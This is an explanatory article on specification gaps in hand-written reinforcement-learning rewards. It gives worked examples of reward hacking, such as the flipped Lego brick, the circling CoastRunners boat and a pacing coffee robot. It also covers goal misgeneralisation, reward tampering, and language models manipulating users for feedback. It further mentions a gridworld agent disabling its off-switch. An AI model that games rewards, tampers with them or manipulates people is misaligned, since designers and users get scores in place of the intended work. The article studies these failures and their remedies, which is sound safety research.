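# Specification gaps in hand-written rewards and task specifications for reinforcement learning

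## What a specification gap is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer decides what earns reward, and hopes that an agent which collects plenty of it will also have done the job. Sometimes the agent collects the reward and leaves the job undone, because the designer forgot a condition or rewarded something measurable that came apart from what mattered. The subject here is specifications that people write: reward functions, automata, logical formulas, lists of subtasks. (A learned reward model, by contrast, is a function that a machine-learning system fits to human judgements of behaviour, and that then supplies the reward in place of a hand-written rule.)

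### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the ways the agent's world can be), a set of actions, and a transition rule, which sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. The model also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

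The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One run of the task is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in that run is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ adds up its rewards,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1},$$

and the agent looks for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

Jueng (2026) teaches this in *Q-Learning Lab* with a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner, eight steps away. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering either of two pits, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for any other step. The shortest route therefore has an undiscounted return of $7 \times (-0.1) + 10 = 9.3$. With Jueng's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, the goal reward on the eighth step is worth about 7, and the total return is 6.38.

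### Two rankings

A reward function and a discount factor together give every trajectory a number, its return, and so rank any two trajectories from the same start. When trajectories are random, expected return ranks probability distributions over them in the same way.

People also rank behaviours. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a goal as a preference relation over distributions of histories, as the designer observes them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defines a human-aligned reward function as one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. From here on, "intended objective" means the ranking of behaviours that the designer would endorse, whether or not it is written down.

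The intended objective is usually not written down, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a set of small test worlds. In each world, the agent observes a reward function $R$ but never sees the performance function $R^*$, which represents the intended objective. Leike, Martic and colleagues call a difference between the two a specification problem. Two standard agents of the time learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden performance function. This is unsurprising, since neither agent had a mechanism for dealing with the difference.

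A specification gap is a pair of behaviours, A and B, that the two rankings order differently. The designer would rather have A, but B earns at least as much:

$$A \succ_{\text{intended}} B \quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}[G(A)] \le \mathbb{E}[G(B)].$$

A specification also has a gap when two outcomes earn the same return but the designer prefers one of them, because nothing in the specification steers the agent towards the preferred one.

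A reward function can rank outcomes sensibly and still have a specification gap. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, work through a driving task in which a safe trip returns 10, a car that stays parked returns 0, and a crash returns −50. A policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$, so it beats staying parked. Knox, in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, marks this as a mismatch with the human ordering. To make staying parked the better choice, the crash would have to score below −90, or below −990 if the policy crashed once in a hundred trips. By choosing these numbers, the designer decides how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

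Muslimani and colleagues also measure how closely a reward matches a person's rankings overall. When there are no ties, their coefficient is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. The four driving behaviours make six pairs, of which five are ranked the same way and one differently, so the coefficient is about 0.67. This is fairly high even though the reward ranks a reckless driver above a parked car, which is a reason to look at the individual pairs as well.

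Reward is only part of what the designer writes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" broadly, for the reward, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards the agent gets along the way. The task specification also includes the rule that ends an episode. On Jueng's board, entering a pit ends the episode. If the pit gave positive instead of negative reward and the termination rule were removed, an agent could collect the pit's reward and then walk on to the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from under-constrained environments because designers repair the first by revising what earns reward and the second by fixing the bug in the environment. But it calls the border fuzzy, since reward and environment specify the task jointly.

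A specification gap is present in the written reward or task before any agent runs. Specification gaming is behaviour that exploits the gap. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples, including a boat in a racing game that circled for bonus points and never finished the course. Many authors call the same thing "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves that term for training and studies gaming at deployment, when a trained model exploits flaws in the task someone has given it. A policy optimises the reward that the designer implemented, so its return can rise even when it isn't achieving the intended outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises engineers to log the real task metrics separately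 from the training reward.

### The Lego brick

The standard example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised its bottom face to one brick's height above the table, about where it would be if the brick were properly stacked. Stacking and flipping form a gap because the designer cares a great deal which one happens, but both earn nearly the same reward and flipping is much easier.

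The original experiment was somewhat more complicated. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) rewarded the arm in stages: 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 once that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.00 for a finished stack. In their table of rewards, they explain that such a height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". They attributed the flip to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. Presumably their reasoning holds for some points on a brick but fails for a point on its underside. While they were designing the reward, another agent learned a grasp that was no use for stacking, and another would not stack because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

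Under the values in that table, a flipped brick could yield at most $150 \times 0.25 = 37.5$ over a 150-step episode, whereas policies that stacked reliably averaged over 100. The reward correctly ranked stacking highest but misranked some of the worse behaviours, and the agent got stuck among those. Muslimani and colleagues point out more generally that two rewards can share a best policy but rank the policies below it differently. A learning agent spends much of its time using these lower-ranked policies.

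Krakovna and colleagues list what a more comprehensive specification of the stack would include:

- the bottom face of the red brick is high off the table;
- its top face is above its bottom face;
- its bottom face is aligned with the top face of the blue brick.

Without the second condition, an upside-down brick resting on the blue one may pass. Without the third, an upright brick standing on any other object of the right height passes. Even together, the three conditions don't require that the arm has let go (the reward in the simpler account did) or that the tower is still standing a second later.

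### Telling a gap from its neighbours

Four other things look like a specification gap from the outside, and the repair is different for each.

**Weak optimisation.** Suppose a student edits Jueng's board so that a pit pays 5 instead of costing 10. The agent now ends up in a pit in ten training runs out of ten. It looks like textbook gaming, and Jueng admits to having first read it that way. But the nearest pit is four steps off and worth about 4.0 in return, while the goal is still worth 6.38. The best policy under the written reward walks to the goal. The agent never found it, because falling into the pit kept ending the episode before the agent could get that far. Raise the pit's reward to 20 and the behaviour looks just the same, except that the pit is now worth 16.86 and the best policy goes there too. The crossover is at 7.774. (Without discounting it would be 9.6, so a pit reward of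 9 sets two different tasks depending on $\gamma$. The discount factor is part of the specification as well.)

The test is to score the intended behaviour under the written reward. If it would have earned more than what the agent did, the agent optimised weakly. This takes only one example of the intended behaviour, whereas Jueng computes the whole optimal policy, which is easy on 25 cells but infeasible for most robots. Jueng classes the 5-point pit as an exploration failure and not a misspecification, which seems a little too simple, because the reward ranks falling into a pit above wandering about harmlessly, and presumably nobody intended that. The specification gap is real, although it doesn't change which behaviour ranks highest. The same is true of the Lego flip, which is a specification error even though this test would attribute it to weak optimisation.

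**Goal misgeneralisation.** Here the reward is right and the agent has learned the wrong thing from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering neatly around obstacles and piling up negative reward that it could observe as it went. Its skill carried over to the new situation and the intended goal did not. (Turning the agent's view upside down produced a plainer failure: it got stuck near the top of the map.)

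What the bad behaviour earns distinguishes gaming from misgeneralisation. Gaming gains written reward, while misgeneralised behaviour scores well in training and then loses reward in a new setting, though the agent still acts competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an agent trained to collect a coin. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the coin usually lay at the end of the level, and when it lay elsewhere the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The broad definition of a specification complicates this case because it includes the training environment, and somebody chose where to put the coins. Still, on the altered level the reward ranks collecting the coin first, as the designer does, so no pair is out of order and there is no gap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that an imperfect specification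 and a bad generalisation can occur together.

**Reward tampering.** Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* places the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That assumption is safe in a sandboxed simulator, but an agent working in the real world may be able to reach the computer that stores its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and explicitly excludes gaming a reward function. In its running example, an agent on a board earns, at each step, the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent would be tampering with the function if it rewrote the program so that rocks counted in its favour, and with the function's input if it fed the program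 a false picture of the board.

Running the designer's original, unaltered reward program on the true state of the world distinguishes a specification gap from tampering. If the program still gives the reward, as it does for the flipped brick, the fault is in the specification. If it doesn't, the agent tampered. This test works less well when the reward comes from a person's judgment, because there is no original copy of the person to run. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that learn to manipulate users into giving good feedback. It chooses to call this gaming, but acknowledges that it could also be described mathematically as modifying the user's reward function.

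In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the reward used to train an earlier version: zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The move surprised people, but the reward matched the designers' goal of winning, and neither the reward nor the goal ranked one way of winning above another.

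The test is to show the designer the whole outcome and ask whether it deserves its score. Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say they have no objective way to tell the two types apart. If "objective" means "from the agent's behaviour alone", that seems right, since both are strange and effective ways to score. The difference is in how the designer ranks the outcomes, so someone has to ask the designer. The timing also matters, because anyone who had asked the commentators at move 37 would have got the wrong answer.

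## Conditions the designer leaves out

The easiest way to create a specification gap is to forget a condition. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

A reward function has to give every outcome a number, so leaving a variable out is equivalent to including it with a weight of zero. Two trajectories that differ only in that variable get the same return. Amodei and colleagues call this implicit indifference, and warn that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about driving rewards with missing attributes. Indifference alone does not make a robot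 favor a route that breaks a vase. If a route around the vase were just as quick, the robot would have no reason to prefer either one, and whether the vase survived would depend on chance.

### A vase on the way to the coffee

Suppose that delivering a cup of coffee pays 1, everything else pays 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One path takes 8 steps and breaks a vase at step 4. Another takes 12 steps and leaves the vase standing. With one factor of 0.9 for each step, the returns are

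$$0.9^{8} \approx 0.430 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{12} \approx 0.282,$$

so the agent breaks the vase. (The formula for $G$ given earlier has one factor of $\gamma$ fewer. The extra factor multiplies every return alike and changes no comparison.)

Now the designer remembers the vase and adds a penalty $p$ for breaking it. The short path is then worth $0.430 - 0.656p$, which drops below 0.282 only if

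$$p > \frac{0.9^{8} - 0.9^{12}}{0.9^{4}} \approx 0.226.$$

A penalty of 0.2 covers the right condition and changes nothing, because the short path still earns 0.299.

The threshold also depends on the vase's position, the length of the detour and the discount factor. If the vase stands at step 7 instead of step 4, the penalty has to exceed 0.31, since a later penalty is discounted more. If the detour takes 20 steps, the threshold is 0.47. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the original paths, it is only 0.038. A penalty of 1 or more would protect the vase on any route, because the coffee reward is never more than 1, but the agent would not fetch the coffee if there were no way around the vase.

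### Why the list stays incomplete

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, ran into a similar difficulty when he tried to write common-sense knowledge in logic. A rowing boat will carry someone across a river if it has oars, doesn't leak, and isn't chained to the bank, but a reader can always think of another condition. He called this the qualification problem. The same problem affects a task specified as "coffee delivered". The cup should be upright, the coffee should still be hot, and the person who receives it should be the one who asked for it.

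McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) states it as the problem of specifying the ways an action does not change the environment. For example, a logical description of carrying a cup down a corridor has to include somehow that the walls stay the same color and nobody's files are deleted. A designer who worries about side effects faces an equally long list of things that *should* not change. A better model of the world doesn't shorten this list. An agent with a perfect simulator can predict exactly how a vase will break, but if the reward leaves out the vase, breaking it doesn't change the agent's return.

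People often manage with incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, imagine hiring a person to carry boxes under a contract that pays for each box and doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it, because her contract also has implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad name, or feel ashamed. Courts and custom supply these terms, and she can work out roughly what they are without asking. A plain reward function has only its written terms, unless the designer adds a method such as inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant.

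Economists and lawyers gave up on complete contracts long ago. Even "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" fails to cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the usual reasons for this with reasons why rewards go wrong:

- The parties can't think of everything, and neither can a designer.
- Working out and drafting more terms costs effort, as does engineering a fuller reward.
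- A court can't verify some conditions. The counterpart is a reward that no known technique can implement.
- The parties sometimes leave a term open because they expect to know more later, much as a designer may plan to revise the reward.

They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The comparison supports this well enough for rewards meant for the open world, but it is less convincing for a five-by-five board, where a designer can list every state.

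In contract theory, when an employer can measure only part of a job, a weaker incentive on that part may work better. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom give the example of a teacher on a fixed salary, who has less reason to teach to the test than one whose pay depends on test scores. This result applies only partly to reinforcement learning, because a teacher has other reasons to teach well, while an agent has only the reward. If the reward leaves out the vase, cutting the reward for coffee from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change the agent's choice, since 0.043 is still more than 0.028. Once there is some penalty for the vase, the cut does help, because the threshold for that penalty falls in proportion, to about 0.023.

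### How much an omission can cost

A broken vase is a limited loss, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain assumptions, the loss from leaving out conditions has no limit. They model the state of the world as a list of $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and they assume the following.

- The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
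- The attributes share a budget. A state $s$ is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises strictly with every attribute.
- Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$.
- The robot has a fixed proxy utility, which is continuous, depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and rises strictly with each of those.
- The robot moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

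If the state converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed part of the budget to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so it could not have been at its maximum.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for disaster. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who goes far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any $u$, however low, and any proxy of this kind, full optimisation drives utility down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse,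 that without compactness the guarantee fails for some proxy.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being compete for users' limited attention, and the proxy objective covers only two of the four. Whichever two it covers, continued optimisation eventually leaves total utility lower than at the start.

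A smaller case makes the arithmetic visible. A robot has ten hours a day to divide between deliveries ($x$ hours) and upkeep of the building ($y$ hours). The designer's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra hour on either job is worth less than the one before, but the reward covers only deliveries. (In the terms of the theorem, the attributes are $\ln x$ and $\ln y$.)

| Deliveries (hours) | Upkeep (hours) | Proxy, $\ln x$ | Utility, $\ln x + \ln y$ |
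|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first the designer gains, because the building was getting more upkeep than it needed. After five hours, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. The last step in the table raises the proxy by less than 0.01 and lowers utility by 2.29, and more such steps are always available.

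The result depends on each of its assumptions. If something outside the robot's control guarantees three hours of upkeep, the robot stops at seven hours of deliveries and a utility of 3.04, which is better than where it began. If utility is simply $x + y$, every split of the ten hours gives the same utility and the omission does no harm. If a separate machine does the upkeep, cutting it frees no time for deliveries, so the robot has no reason to cut it. The designer can also end up better off by stopping the robot early, since the theorem concerns the eventual outcome.

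The theorem assumes that everything competes with everything else, which is its least realistic assumption for an office. A coffee robot gains nothing by damaging paintings on a floor it never visits. The theorem is therefore better evidence about systems that divide one scarce resource, such as attention or money, than about robots that bump into furniture, because those robots endanger only the objects along their route.

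Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two repairs. The first is to let the person keep replacing the proxy. If the robot never wastes resources, this makes steady improvement possible for as long as some attributes matter more than others per unit of budget. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. The second repair is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that, with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the ten-hour example, this would be safe but would improve nothing, because upkeep would stay at eight hours and deliveries at two.

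### A general penalty on side effects

Holding the omitted attributes fixed would be easier if somebody could list them. Side-effect penalties are an attempt to do without the list. The reward becomes

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state that stands for how things would otherwise be, $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In effect, the designer tells the agent to leave everything alone unless the task is worth the disturbance.

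The hard part is choosing $d$. Counting the differences between two states depends heavily on how the designer describes a state; Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options instead. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$: 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually something in between that shrinks with distance. Their measure is the average loss of reachability over all states. If the agent is now in state $c$, the baseline state is $b$, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all the states there are, then

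$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(b; z_i) - R(c; z_i)\big).$$

In an office with one vase, the vase is intact in half of the possible states. Breaking it makes all of those states unreachable, so $d = 0.5$ if distance is ignored. In the coffee example, the agent would go around the vase once $\beta$ exceeded about 0.45, leaving aside any penalty on the delivery itself. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase, but still has to find a value of $\beta$ that is large enough.

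An older measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability only partly fixes this. With a hundred vases, and again ignoring distance, breaking one puts half of the states out of reach and breaking all of them puts nearly all out of reach. The other ninety-nine vases together therefore add slightly less to the penalty than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would help but would require someone to supply the weights.

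Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each one the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best return it could get under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

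The auxiliary rewards can be random. The idea is that breaking equipment or wedging a crate into a corner changes what the agent could achieve under almost any goal, and so probably under the one the designer should have written. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and his co-authors wanted this because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

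### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues tested their agent in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect or perverse incentive to avoid. With a perfect model of the world for planning, the agent passed all five. A version that learned without a model passed four and failed the other by disabling its off-switch. The version of relative reachability they tested passed three, and an ordinary learner with no penalty passed two. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to get good behaviour. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode, which wiped out every auxiliary value and left a negative reward of $1 - \lambda$.

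Krakovna and colleagues also report near-perfect scores in their gridworlds for the best combinations of baseline and measure. But they chose the penalty weight $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each world, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the hidden performance function, which stands in for the intended objective. A designer who had that function wouldn't need the penalty. So these experiments show that a good weight exists for each of these worlds, but not how to find one elsewhere.

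*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used it in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* to scale up attainable utility preservation, with a single auxiliary reward learned from random exploration. The agent earned reward for building grey cells or removing red ones, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. They compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without a side-effect penalty.

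The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, but unevenly. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent earned 111% of PPO's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. In an easier, static building task, it caused about 28% as many side effects as PPO. When that task had more green cells, the figure rose to 63% and the agent earned less than PPO. In the removal task, it avoided only a quarter of the damage. These tasks are a fairer test than the gridworlds because the researchers tuned most of their settings on one task and reused them on the others. When they set the penalty too high, the agent stopped moving.

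The designer can also set the strength by limiting how much expected task reward the agent may give up for caution. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 survey, describes methods that use such a limit, called the "slack". The detour in the coffee example lowers that reward by 0.148, so an agent with a slack of 0.1 would still break the vase.

### Choosing the baseline

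Every one of these penalties needs a baseline, and the obvious choices all go wrong somewhere.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people make. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents took the sushi off the belt whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility.

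A designer can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to keep the sushi from the customer, who would have eaten it anyway. But if an agent earns reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In the tests, agents with this baseline often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

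The stepwise baseline compares the outcome of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped that action. This removes the reason to put the vase back, and Krakovna and colleagues recommended it in 2018. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described a case where it fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. They therefore recommended returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

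Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own earlier action. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the point of the task and opening the door was only a means. Making that distinction requires information about the intended objective, which the penalty was meant to work without.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. For a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may not be passive at all. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't count coffee that the agent spilled there. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to write that default specifically for driving. The 2020 method takes the baseline policy as given. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman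 and Bayati, 2026) extends the penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its weight automatically, but its method still needs a baseline action.

Even a well-chosen baseline does not settle when a side effect is worth accepting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment which trauma patients urgently need, so nobody minds if the vase breaks. They then imagine that the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will make their recovery less likely. The penalty is the same in both cases because the boxes, the vase and the reachable states are the same.

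## Proxies, weights and shaping rewards that mislead

A designer can also create a specification gap through the terms included in the reward. The reward may be based on something that only tends to accompany success, or it may give the right attributes the wrong weights. It may also give so much credit for intermediate steps that the agent scores higher by repeating them than by reaching the goal.

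### Rewarding a correlate of success

Good drivers mostly keep near the middle of their lane, so it seems reasonable to reward a car for being there. Knox and colleagues describe a racing reward that pays, at each step,

$$r = v(\cos\alpha - d),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed along the road, $\alpha$ is the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ is the distance from the middle. A car pointing straight down the centre line at speed 20 earns 20 per step. If it runs 0.3 off centre, it has to go faster than 28.6 to earn more. Racing drivers cut corners to save time, but under this reward a line that is 10% faster and slightly off centre loses. The designers themselves reported that their cars did not take the best lines because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

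Lane-keeping is correlated with good driving among the drivers people have watched. But an agent also tries policies that nobody has watched, and it keeps the ones that score well on lane-keeping, whatever else they do. This is the usual explanation of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Progress towards a destination is hard to measure. Many driving rewards use speed or distance travelled, but a car can earn these rewards while driving away from its destination (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*). Straight-line distance to the destination fixes this but ignores the roads. Distance along the route is better, but Knox and colleagues show that it is still flawed. Suppose one taxi always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and never starts the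 rest. Both average half a route of progress, so they earn the same reward, even though most passengers would much rather have a taxi cancelled than be left halfway.

### Getting the weights wrong

Attributes that belong in the reward can also conflict. A car rewarded for saving fuel will avoid hard acceleration, which it may need to escape a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this does no harm if the weights are right, because a crash would then far outweigh the fuel used in one burst of acceleration. Trading one true attribute for another can leave the designer better off, whereas optimising a proxy can raise the proxy and lower everything the designer cares about. This argument relies heavily on the designer choosing the right weights.

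Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the rewards they reviewed just add up their terms, and they object that a plain sum gives no priority to safety. The terms still have implicit weights, because each term's size and units determine how much it contributes to the total. A designer who never wrote down a weight may not notice the implicit ones.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, trained an agent with a reward that, according to Knox and colleagues, gave 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore reduced the reward by the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress, plus whatever the car would have earned on the rest of the trip. Another reward in their sample subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.1 for every tenth of a second. A car stuck behind an obstacle would lose 12 by waiting twelve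 seconds, but less by driving into the obstacle, because the collision would end the episode and the time penalty.

As the earlier driving example showed, the returns for a completed trip, a crash and staying parked determine how much risk a reward accepts. If a car completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, the reward ranks driving and staying parked equally when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{complete}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

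which gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{complete}) - G(\text{crash})}.$$

Knox and colleagues call this $p$ the indifference point. Any car that completes more than this share of its trips scores better by driving than by staying parked.

Suppose that a 10 km trip returns 40 if completed, 0 if the car stays parked, and −60 if it crashes. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when the probability of completing a trip is $p = 60/100 = 0.6$, or three completed trips for every two crashes. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the car drives $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ full trips plus half a trip per crash, which is 20 km. To move this break-even point to one crash per 100,000 km, a designer would have to set the return for a crash to −399,980, a number few people would reach by choosing a penalty that looks severe.

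Counting the same harm twice also distorts the weights. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills, damage to the car counts under both. Deleting either penalty would leave out other harms, since collisions also hurt people and repair bills also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and the car's own repairs, and dropping the last part.

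### Rewarding steps on the way

If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent has almost nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for apparent progress. These often speed up learning, but they can change which behavior earns the most reward.

The best-known failure comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

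Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward. In OpenAI's account they look more like a proxy, because the points were the game's existing score rather than something added to help the agent learn. The classification matters less than the fact that the targets reappeared, which let the agent collect the same points indefinitely, while it could finish the race only once.

A deliberate shaping reward had failed in much the same way in 1998. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

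The coffee robot shows how small such a bonus can be. Suppose the desk is eight steps away, delivery pays 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and there is no time limit. The designer adds 0.1 for every step that brings the robot closer. With one factor of $\gamma$ per step, as before, the direct route earns

$$0.99^8 + 0.1\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^8) \approx 0.923 + 0.765 = 1.688.$$

A robot that takes one step forward and one step back, forever, earns the bonus on every odd step:

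$$0.1\,(0.99 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 + \dots) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 4.975.$$

The agent that paces never delivers the coffee, but it earns almost three times as much reward as one that takes the direct route. Pacing earns more whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.022, or 1/45 of the delivery reward.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

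$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The shaping term $F$ gives the agent reward when it moves to a better state and takes that reward away when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $F$ to a reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

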